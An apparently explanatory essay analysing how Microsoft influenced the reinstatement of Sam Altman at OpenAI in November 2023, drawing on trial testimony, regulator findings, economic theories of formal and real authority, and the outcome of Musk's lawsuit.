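OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money. In 2022 it lost $540 million on revenue of less than $30 million. By November 2023 it was reportedly earning about $80 million a month, but it was also hiring fast, and running ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day, or about $21 million a month, by one April estimate. Kahn thought it unclear whether OpenAI could keep operating without further payments from Microsoft, which had so far paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had most recently committed.

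Other investors could not easily have filled the gap. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but the money would have gone to employees selling their stakes, not to OpenAI.

Microsoft's money had already affected OpenAI's priorities. Murati's notes show that the goal cited most often inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested again, according to GeekWire, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was less than a third of the target and Microsoft invested anyway, so either the target covered a later period or Microsoft did not insist on it.

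Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, which had worried Nadella long before the crisis. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more profitable business. GeekWire reported that the "massive dependency" Nadella described at the trial arose because Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core AI development. He called the investment a "one-way door", a decision that would be hard to reverse.

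Microsoft's shares fell 3% on the evening of the firing, equivalent to about $82 billion of the company's $2.75 trillion value. That is more than six times what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. After-hours prices are a poor guide to lasting value, but a fall that large gave Nadella a reason to act before trading resumed on Monday.

Kahn argued that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing and hold back the next payment unless the directors reinstated Altman. OpenAI might have sued, but its business could have been seriously damaged before a court acted. Nothing in the published messages or testimony indicates that Nadella made this threat. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership", according to Albergotti.

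Nadella may not have needed to say anything, because the directors knew that Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's merger regulator, later reviewed internal documents from both companies. It concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft's control of computing gave it a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI.

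Cutting off OpenAI's computing power would have hurt Microsoft too. Its licence let it keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers, but it relied on OpenAI's researchers to build the next ones. Hiring those researchers was a much better way to protect its products.

### A subsidiary ready by Saturday night

Microsoft first tried to calm people by publicly backing Murati as interim chief executive on Friday. Nadella testified that he also tried to assure customers that their services would continue, Courthouse News reported.

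At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he could talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." The messages do not show what the idea was, but that evening Nadella forwarded him a note from Brad Smith about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman answered "kk".

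Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* describes the subsidiary as already established the morning after the firing. Smith's note shows that Microsoft had prepared it by Saturday evening but had not yet registered it.

The plan strengthened Altman's position before the public knew about it. When he negotiated with the directors that weekend, he could turn down a poor offer because he had somewhere else to go, backed by Microsoft's money and computing power.

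Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Sunday night, Murati told a director that she planned to bring both men back. The directors replaced her with Shear. At 11:53 that night, less than seven hours before the New York stock market opened, Nadella announced on X that Altman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. Altman continued to negotiate his return to OpenAI, and Microsoft never had to use the subsidiary.

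In his deposition, Nadella described the move as a choice "in a world of bad choices". He said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors. He had reason to fear this, as Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered on Monday to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

Nadella also testified that he wanted to help the directors "get control of their own employees", Luciano-Adams reported. Offering those employees jobs elsewhere seems unlikely to have helped the directors do this, unless they gave in to the employees.

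Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. This would have matched employees' pay and their unvested equity, which OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned. It was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. The average was about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, although senior people would presumably have received far more than junior ones.

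*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported a higher figure from the trial, where Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. Most likely, $25 billion was an estimate and $29 billion an upper limit. A change in the value of employees' stakes could also account for the gap. In the week before the firing, sellers were offering private OpenAI shares at prices that valued the company above $100 billion, compared with $86 billion in the planned purchase led by Thrive. Stakes worth $25 billion at the $86 billion valuation would be worth about $29 billion at $100 billion. The match may be a coincidence, since the $25 billion estimate also included pay.

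### The employees' letter

OpenAI's employees sent a letter to the board on Monday 20 November, hours after Nadella's announcement. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that every current director resign. Otherwise, they might resign and join Microsoft's new subsidiary. They added that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the text published by Money Central.

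*OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* (Fox Business) reported that more than 500 people had signed. The total soon passed 700, equal to about nine in ten of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, though the Associated Press could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed.

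An engineer with an unvested stake worth $2 million on paper would ordinarily lose both the salary and the stake by resigning. Signing the letter carried much less risk, so the directors might reasonably have expected many of the signatories to stay. With Microsoft's offer, the same engineer could keep a salary, work with the same colleagues under Altman and perhaps recover the stake. It is unclear how many employees knew on Monday that Microsoft meant to match their equity, because the letter's passage about Microsoft mentions only jobs. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any of them who wanted to come.

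Staying at OpenAI without Altman had also become less attractive. Thrive had not yet wired the money for employees' shares, and the South China Morning Post reported that Thrive was going ahead with the purchase on the assumption that he would return. Fortune (2023) pointed out that employees therefore also had a lot to lose by following Altman to Microsoft. Many of them probably preferred having him back at OpenAI to moving, and threatened to move to bring that about.

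Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. She said it also "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Her testimony is the best direct evidence of Microsoft's effect on the decision because she helped make it. But she had some reason to stress that effect, since it is less embarrassing to give in to one of the world's largest companies than to have lost the confidence of nine in ten employees.

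### The messages about new directors

By Tuesday 21 November the directors were discussing who would replace them, and Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about the candidates. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had begun these discussions. The messages fit his account, at least for Altman, who asked whether one candidate would "be ok with you". Nadella replied "No".

Many of the names became public during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, when GeekWire compared the new version of the messages with the redacted one. These were some of the people they discussed:

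| Candidate | Background | Microsoft's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott: "Strong strong no"; Nadella also objected | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive | Smith suggested her | Not appointed |
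| Leslie Kilgore | Former Netflix marketing chief | Smith suggested her | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him too risky | Joined in November 2023 |

Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Musk's lawyer asked him why none of the candidates he had suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up", and had mostly proposed general business leaders.

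Altman eventually proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. None of the three seems to have been Microsoft's idea. The employees had named Taylor, a software executive, in their letter the day before, and D'Angelo was already a director. Smith called Summers smart "but so mercurial". Altman said he would accept Summers anyway and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, according to The American Bazaar, and none of them joined the board that November.

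Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When a lawyer asked what recourse Microsoft would have had, he answered "None". Taylor also noted that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. Both were right about Microsoft's formal rights.

Atkins reported that Nadella also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Unnamed people familiar with Microsoft's thinking told reporters that week that it would accept Altman's return only if the existing directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance so that nothing similar could happen again. Microsoft could set these conditions without demanding Altman's return, but it was not simply leaving the matter to the board.

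The effect of the objections to Greene and Gordon is harder to judge. Neither joined the board, but most of the people Microsoft liked didn't join either, and Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft was consulted only through Altman, after the directors had agreed in principle to his return, and that its role was "not decisive". Still, Altman was asking for Microsoft's consent as well as its ideas. He was also negotiating with the directors, so he could have presented a firm refusal from Nadella as his own objection.

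Microsoft was reportedly thinking of asking for a larger role on the board, which it had previously avoided for fear of angering regulators. This supports the view that competition law was one reason it had no seat in November 2023. The regulator also found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit, which it never used, and that the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Brockman's 2019 email to Fortune was therefore accurate. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit board, and it gave up that right in July 2024.

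### Why the directors gave way

All weekend, the directors resisted pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own executives to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night they appointed Shear instead. Nadella's public offer, the employees' letter and Sutskever's change of sides all came within about a day of that appointment. By Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to Altman's return.

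OpenAI's employees were loyal to Altman before Microsoft made its offer. Several researchers had resigned by Friday night, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of others had told Altman and Brockman they would do the same. The regulator found that OpenAI's staff and executives organised the letter themselves. Without Microsoft's offer, some employees would probably have joined rivals or a new company founded by Altman. But fewer would have been likely to leave at once, since a new company would have needed time to find comparable money and computing power.

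The regulator called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that he, OpenAI's executives and its staff had each played an important part. Its judgement deserves weight because it saw internal documents that neither company has published. However, it was deciding whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, so it did not need to rank the causes of Altman's return.

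Other investors, including Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global, also pressed the directors. Some considered writing down their holdings to zero, which would have taken no money from OpenAI but would have made it harder for the company to raise more. Kahn thought these investors' best leverage was through the employees, who stood to lose a great deal if the share purchase collapsed. That makes it difficult to separate the investors' influence from the staff's.

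Murati supported Altman's return because she thought the firing could destroy the company, although she had reason to distrust him. She testified that he had once told her, untruthfully, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of her remarks at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, reported her saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Toner, however, testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the one deciding it. When Murati tried to rehire Altman, the directors lost the successor they had chosen two days earlier. They then replaced her, and employees added this to the grievances in their letter.

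After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted him, because only four directors remained after the removal of Altman and Brockman. But he had written the case against Altman, and he was now calling for his own resignation. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt to save OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported. Fortune judged on Monday that D'Angelo was the director most likely to change his mind next.

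The directors made the pressure harder to resist by failing to explain themselves. Nadella testified that Microsoft's first concern was whether fraud, a security problem or some other serious misconduct lay behind the firing. On Saturday Lightcap told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication". So employees saw a popular chief executive lose his job for a reason their own managers made sound minor. A detailed account from the directors might have won some of them over.

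Nobody can say how many employees would have resigned without Microsoft's offer, or whether the directors would have given in if the employees had had no new employer to name. Toner stressed Microsoft's offer and Sutskever stressed the danger that OpenAI would collapse, but these explanations are compatible because the offer made a collapse more likely. The employees' threat was probably necessary, since a Microsoft subsidiary that none of them joined would have put little pressure on anyone. Microsoft's offer made that threat much more dangerous to ignore, and it may well have made the directors give in after they had withstood a whole weekend of pressure without it.

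## Did Microsoft control OpenAI without a seat?

Microsoft did not control OpenAI in November 2023, if control means the ability to decide who runs a company. Microsoft could make it very hard for the board to stand by its decision to fire Altman, and people disagree about whether that counts as control. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft was in control, Microsoft and OpenAI denied it, and no court has settled the matter. Economists have long distinguished the right to make a decision from the power to affect it, which makes the disagreement easier to judge.

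### The right to decide and the power to influence

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A subordinate who knows more than a superior can have real authority without formal authority. In the model, the superior can always overrule the subordinate, but a superior who has not studied the question does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess, as long as their aims overlap enough.

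Suppose, for illustration, that a board looks closely at one decision in five and the chief executive has a well-researched proposal for nine in ten. The chief executive then effectively makes 72% of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9) without having the right to make any of them.

This model describes OpenAI before the firing fairly well. Directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, so Altman had real authority over the launch regardless of the bylaws. The dismissal also fits the model. Sutskever and Murati gave the outside directors information that did not come from Altman, and the directors then used the right they had always had to fire him.

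The model explains Altman's return less well. The directors reversed their decision because they faced a threat that nearly everyone would leave, not because they had learned that Altman knew better. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model, in which the subordinate never expects to lose from the superior's choice. They note that quitting would matter if the superior's preferred choice could seriously harm the subordinate, which is much closer to what happened at OpenAI.

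Microsoft does not fit the model neatly either. Aghion and Tirole point out that ordinary shareholders have formal authority over only a few matters, including mergers and the election of directors. Microsoft had a say over mergers but not over directors. It had no real authority over the dismissal on 17 November because it found out too late to advise anyone. Its influence four days later came mainly from what it could offer OpenAI's employees, not from knowing more than the directors did.

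### Decisions that contracts leave out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the problem that no contract can cover every situation. The parties can list some rights, called specific rights, and the owner of an asset keeps all the others, called residual rights. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer and then learns something that makes another print run profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. The publisher can still offer to pay for it, but the printer can refuse and so can ask for more money.

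Microsoft's approval rights, its licence and its position as cloud supplier were specific rights. No known contract between the companies covered the choice of chief executive, so the nonprofit board kept the residual right to make that decision and used it to fire Altman. Microsoft had residual rights too. Nothing in the published terms stopped it from hiring OpenAI's employees, and it could use its own money and data centres as it liked. It used these rights when it offered Altman and his colleagues jobs.

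Hart and Moore (1990) argue in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that a firm's owner can dismiss particular workers by denying them the use of its assets, while an outsider who does business with the firm can only "fire" all of it, by ceasing to deal with it. Microsoft was an outsider in this sense. It could not remove D'Angelo or reinstate Altman, and cutting off OpenAI would have hurt Microsoft too.

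Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees got around this limit. Microsoft could take the employees without the directors because it had the computing power and the licence to OpenAI's existing technology that the employees would need to continue their work. Few ordinary customers could keep a supplier's whole workforce productive.

Hart and Moore illustrate the importance of access with a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning to cook something that a rich customer values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later reach an agreement with both the skipper and the customer, and an equal three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the skill cost to learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace, and split the 240 with the customer, receiving 120. OpenAI's employees had needed the nonprofit board's consent to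 go on using the company's models and computers. Microsoft offered them a way to continue that required only its own consent.

Hart and Moore also distinguish control over a firm's assets from a claim on its profits, since a company can buy a share of another firm's profits by contract without gaining any say in how that firm operates. Microsoft's very large share of OpenAI's capital is therefore weak evidence of control by itself, and it gave Microsoft power over Major Decisions only because the contract granted that power.

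### A bargaining example

In a negotiation, each side's strength depends heavily on what it would have if the talks failed. The numbers below are illustrative. OpenAI is worth 100 if the directors reach an agreement with Altman and the staff. The directors value it as a way to pursue the nonprofit's mission, while Altman and the staff value it for their work, pay and equity. The two sides split equally whatever they gain by agreeing.

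| | Before Microsoft's offer | After Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Directors, if talks fail | 60 | 10 |
| Altman and staff, if talks fail | 20 | 60 |
| Gain from an agreement | 20 | 30 |
| Directors' share of an agreement | 70 | 25 |
| Altman and staff's share of an agreement | 30 | 75 |

If the talks had failed before Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees, the directors would have kept most of a working company, because many employees would have lost too much by leaving. After the offer, failed talks would have left the directors with the models and the OpenAI name but few employees. Microsoft has no vote in this example and takes no part in the talks, so it influences the agreement only by changing what would happen if they failed.

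The direction of the result does not depend on these numbers. Under an equal split, the directors receive 50 plus half the difference between their fallback and the other side's, so they get less if the employees' alternative improves or if the directors would be left with fewer staff. The two sides actually bargained over jobs and board seats, which are harder to divide. Still, the directors kept only one of their four seats and had to take Altman back, which looks much closer to 25 than to 70.

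The second column assumes that the directors fully believed the employees' threat. If they saw only a 50% chance that the staff would leave, each side's expected fallback would be halfway between the two columns, at 35 for the directors and 40 for Altman and the staff. The directors' share would then be 47.5. Toner's testimony that Microsoft made the threat more credible is important because the directors' share depends on how likely they thought the staff were to leave.

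Toner also reportedly told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. If the directors had valued a nearly empty OpenAI at 50 instead of 10, the two fallbacks would have added up to 110, more than the 100 available from an agreement, and the directors would have let the staff leave.

Microsoft's offer may have changed the directors' minds partly because it changed what would happen to the research if OpenAI collapsed. The work might have slowed down if the researchers had scattered, but if they had all moved to Microsoft, it would have continued at a company with no duty to the nonprofit's mission. This is an inference, but it would explain why Toner said the offer changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, and not only their chances of keeping the staff.

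### The case that Microsoft was in control

In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His lawyers later cited Microsoft's approval rights, its share of the capital and its influence over the choice of directors as evidence. His complaint also alleged that Altman and Brockman had filled the board with allies, and that Microsoft used its observer seat to "keep a close eye on its non-profit golden goose".

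According to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives record a wish not "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). Somebody at the meeting therefore saw the relationship as close to ownership, but the quoted words are too brief to show whether the speaker meant control over decisions, a large claim on profits or rights to the technology. The speaker may also have been worried about how the partnership would look to others.

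Nadella made a similar remark during the 2023 crisis, when he said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later explained that he had been talking about technology, which is believable because the two companies' products were closely tied and he had customers to reassure that week. But Microsoft's place in the technology allowed it to offer OpenAI's employees jobs, so the remark described the main source of its influence even if Nadella was not thinking about governance.

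Microsoft and OpenAI replied that a partner with a veto over some transactions does not run the company. Grossman and Hart make a comparable point about lenders. A firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures a loan, but it still owns the machine and decides how to use it.

The firing supports this reply, because a company that controlled OpenAI would not have learned about a new chief executive only minutes ahead. Musk's best evidence comes from the following days, when Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could accept particular directors. Microsoft had real influence then, but the old board was losing its staff and Altman was looking for support, so this doesn't show that Microsoft could choose directors in normal times.

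Musk's argument also depends on combining powers that did different things. Microsoft's approval rights and capital contributions mattered when OpenAI wanted to merge or restructure, and Microsoft used neither to bring Altman back. It influenced the choice of directors because it could hire OpenAI's staff. A wealthy rival with no stake in OpenAI could also have offered them jobs, as Salesforce did, though it would have lacked Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology.

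The closest thing to an official answer came from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not acquired de facto control, which is a higher level of control under British merger law. That conclusion fits the evidence better than either side's account in the lawsuit, because Microsoft was more than a supplier with a few vetoes but could not decide on its own what OpenAI would do.

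### What the court decided

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have restricted OpenAI and Microsoft while the case continued. Musk's side had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win, and the judge had only a limited record. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) addresses the links between the two companies twice.

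Musk's company xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors. xAI relied mainly on news articles, which the judge gave little weight. She found no evidence that Microsoft had agreed to such a boycott, and wrote that a close business relationship does not by itself make one company responsible for the other's behavior. She did not rule on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

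The judge also considered the two people who had connected the companies' boards. Hoffman had been a director of both, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had held the non-voting observer seat. Both had left before Musk's side added the claim in November 2024, Templeton about four months earlier. The judge found no evidence that a similar overlap was imminent, so there was no present or threatened harm for an injunction to prevent. She dismissed the claim without deciding whether either arrangement had broken the law.

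The January 2026 order sent a different claim to trial, that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty. Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty and gave them substantial help, but not that it controlled them. An accountant who knowingly helps a trustee hide improper payments can be liable without power over the trustee.

Microsoft argued that it had not known of any breach. The judge pointed to the notes from October 2020 and to a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Scott wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could build a closed, for-profit business on top of it. In Microsoft's favor, no witness had testified that anyone told Microsoft about duties to Musk, and OpenAI had promised in three successive sets of agreements that it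 was not breaking obligations to anyone else.

At that stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so she decided only that a jury could reasonably find that Microsoft knew. The words "effectively owning" helped Musk get to trial as evidence of Microsoft's knowledge, but the judge did not find that they were true.

Musk narrowed the case before trial by dropping his fraud claims. Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were the only two of the complaint's original 26 claims that remained against OpenAI and its leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft was accused of helping with the breach of trust, so the claim against it could succeed only if that breach had occurred.

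On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit.

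Musk had three years to sue and filed his suit in August 2024. The jury must therefore have concluded that he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrongdoing by August 2021, more than two years before the board fired Altman. It did not need to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to donors, whether Microsoft had helped, or how much power Microsoft had in November 2023.

Musk's public post in 2020 saying that Microsoft had captured OpenAI may have hurt his case. It was hard to reconcile with his argument that he discovered the full extent of the wrongdoing only in 2023, when Microsoft committed the $10 billion. Nobody outside the jury knows how much weight the jurors gave the post.

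Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only that he intended to appeal, despite its headline. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which he should have known was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if Musk won, a new trial would probably concern promises to donors, with Microsoft's control at most a side issue.

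The antitrust claims that the judge had set aside for a second phase are more relevant to control. One relies on a law against acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, so a court might have to examine what Microsoft had acquired. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported in July that Musk had won an order that could allow those claims to go forward, but they doubted that the claims were strong because the judge was sceptical. After the verdict, she had said there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

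ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Why a board with the legal power lost

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers a broader explanation for the directors' defeat. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who want to keep control then have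 a reason to pollute before a bidder appears.

Founders can try to prevent this by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI did. The chapter suggests this was the wrong protection, because the greatest danger to OpenAI's directors came from what it calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company needs to operate. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but OpenAI's researchers could stop working and Microsoft could withdraw its computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

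This account explains why OpenAI's legal protections did so little to help the directors, and it fits the bargaining example well. It is less convincing about motives. Employees had a lot of money at stake, but their signatures on the letter cannot show whether that mattered more to them than loyalty to Altman. Microsoft most wanted to keep its supply of models, which is a commercial aim but not necessarily a preference for taking more risk. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened, and it was published before the 2026 testimony.

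It proposes tying employees' shares to safety results, so they would receive fewer if the company caused serious harm. But somebody would have to measure safety, and some harms might appear only long after the employees had been paid. Another suggestion is to borrow money on terms that become more expensive if the company abandons its mission. A start-up could then pay suppliers in cash instead of shares, if it found lenders who accepted the terms. Neither proposal would give a company a second source of computing power, so a supplier like Microsoft would still have considerable influence.

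A competing view is that the structure worked as written but the directors carried out their decision badly. OpenAI's founders wanted a board that could dismiss the chief executive against investors' wishes, and four directors did that. No investor could veto the decision, and no court overturned it. On this view, the directors failed to keep Altman out because they had not won over the staff or their own interim chief executive. Sutskever's admission that the process was rushed supports this account.

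Better preparation would have improved the directors' position in the bargaining example. Suppose a detailed explanation had persuaded enough employees to stay that the directors' fallback rose from 10 to 40 and Altman's fell from 60 to 40. The directors' share would have doubled from 25 to 50, which might have been enough to keep Altman out, or at least to keep more of their seats. OpenAI's dependence on its staff and on Microsoft made a mass departure dangerous, but the directors' mistakes made it much more likely that nearly everyone would threaten to leave. Poor execution is therefore a large part of the explanation, even if the *Harvard Law Review* chapter is right that the structure left the board exposed.

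Others might conclude that OpenAI should have given its largest investors a voice from the start. An investor with a regular way to raise concerns has less reason to rely on threats, and directors who hear from it are less likely to misjudge its reaction. Grossman and Hart's theory also gives an economic argument for sharing control, because a company may invest too little in a partnership if its partner can later make decisions that destroy the investment's value. Microsoft had much to lose from such decisions because it had diverted scarce computing power to OpenAI.

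But giving one side more control leaves the other with less, as Grossman and Hart stress, and the nonprofit existed partly to make decisions that investors would dislike. Microsoft also never used its early right to appoint a director and committed most of its money after that right had ended, so it evidently thought it could manage without a director on the board.
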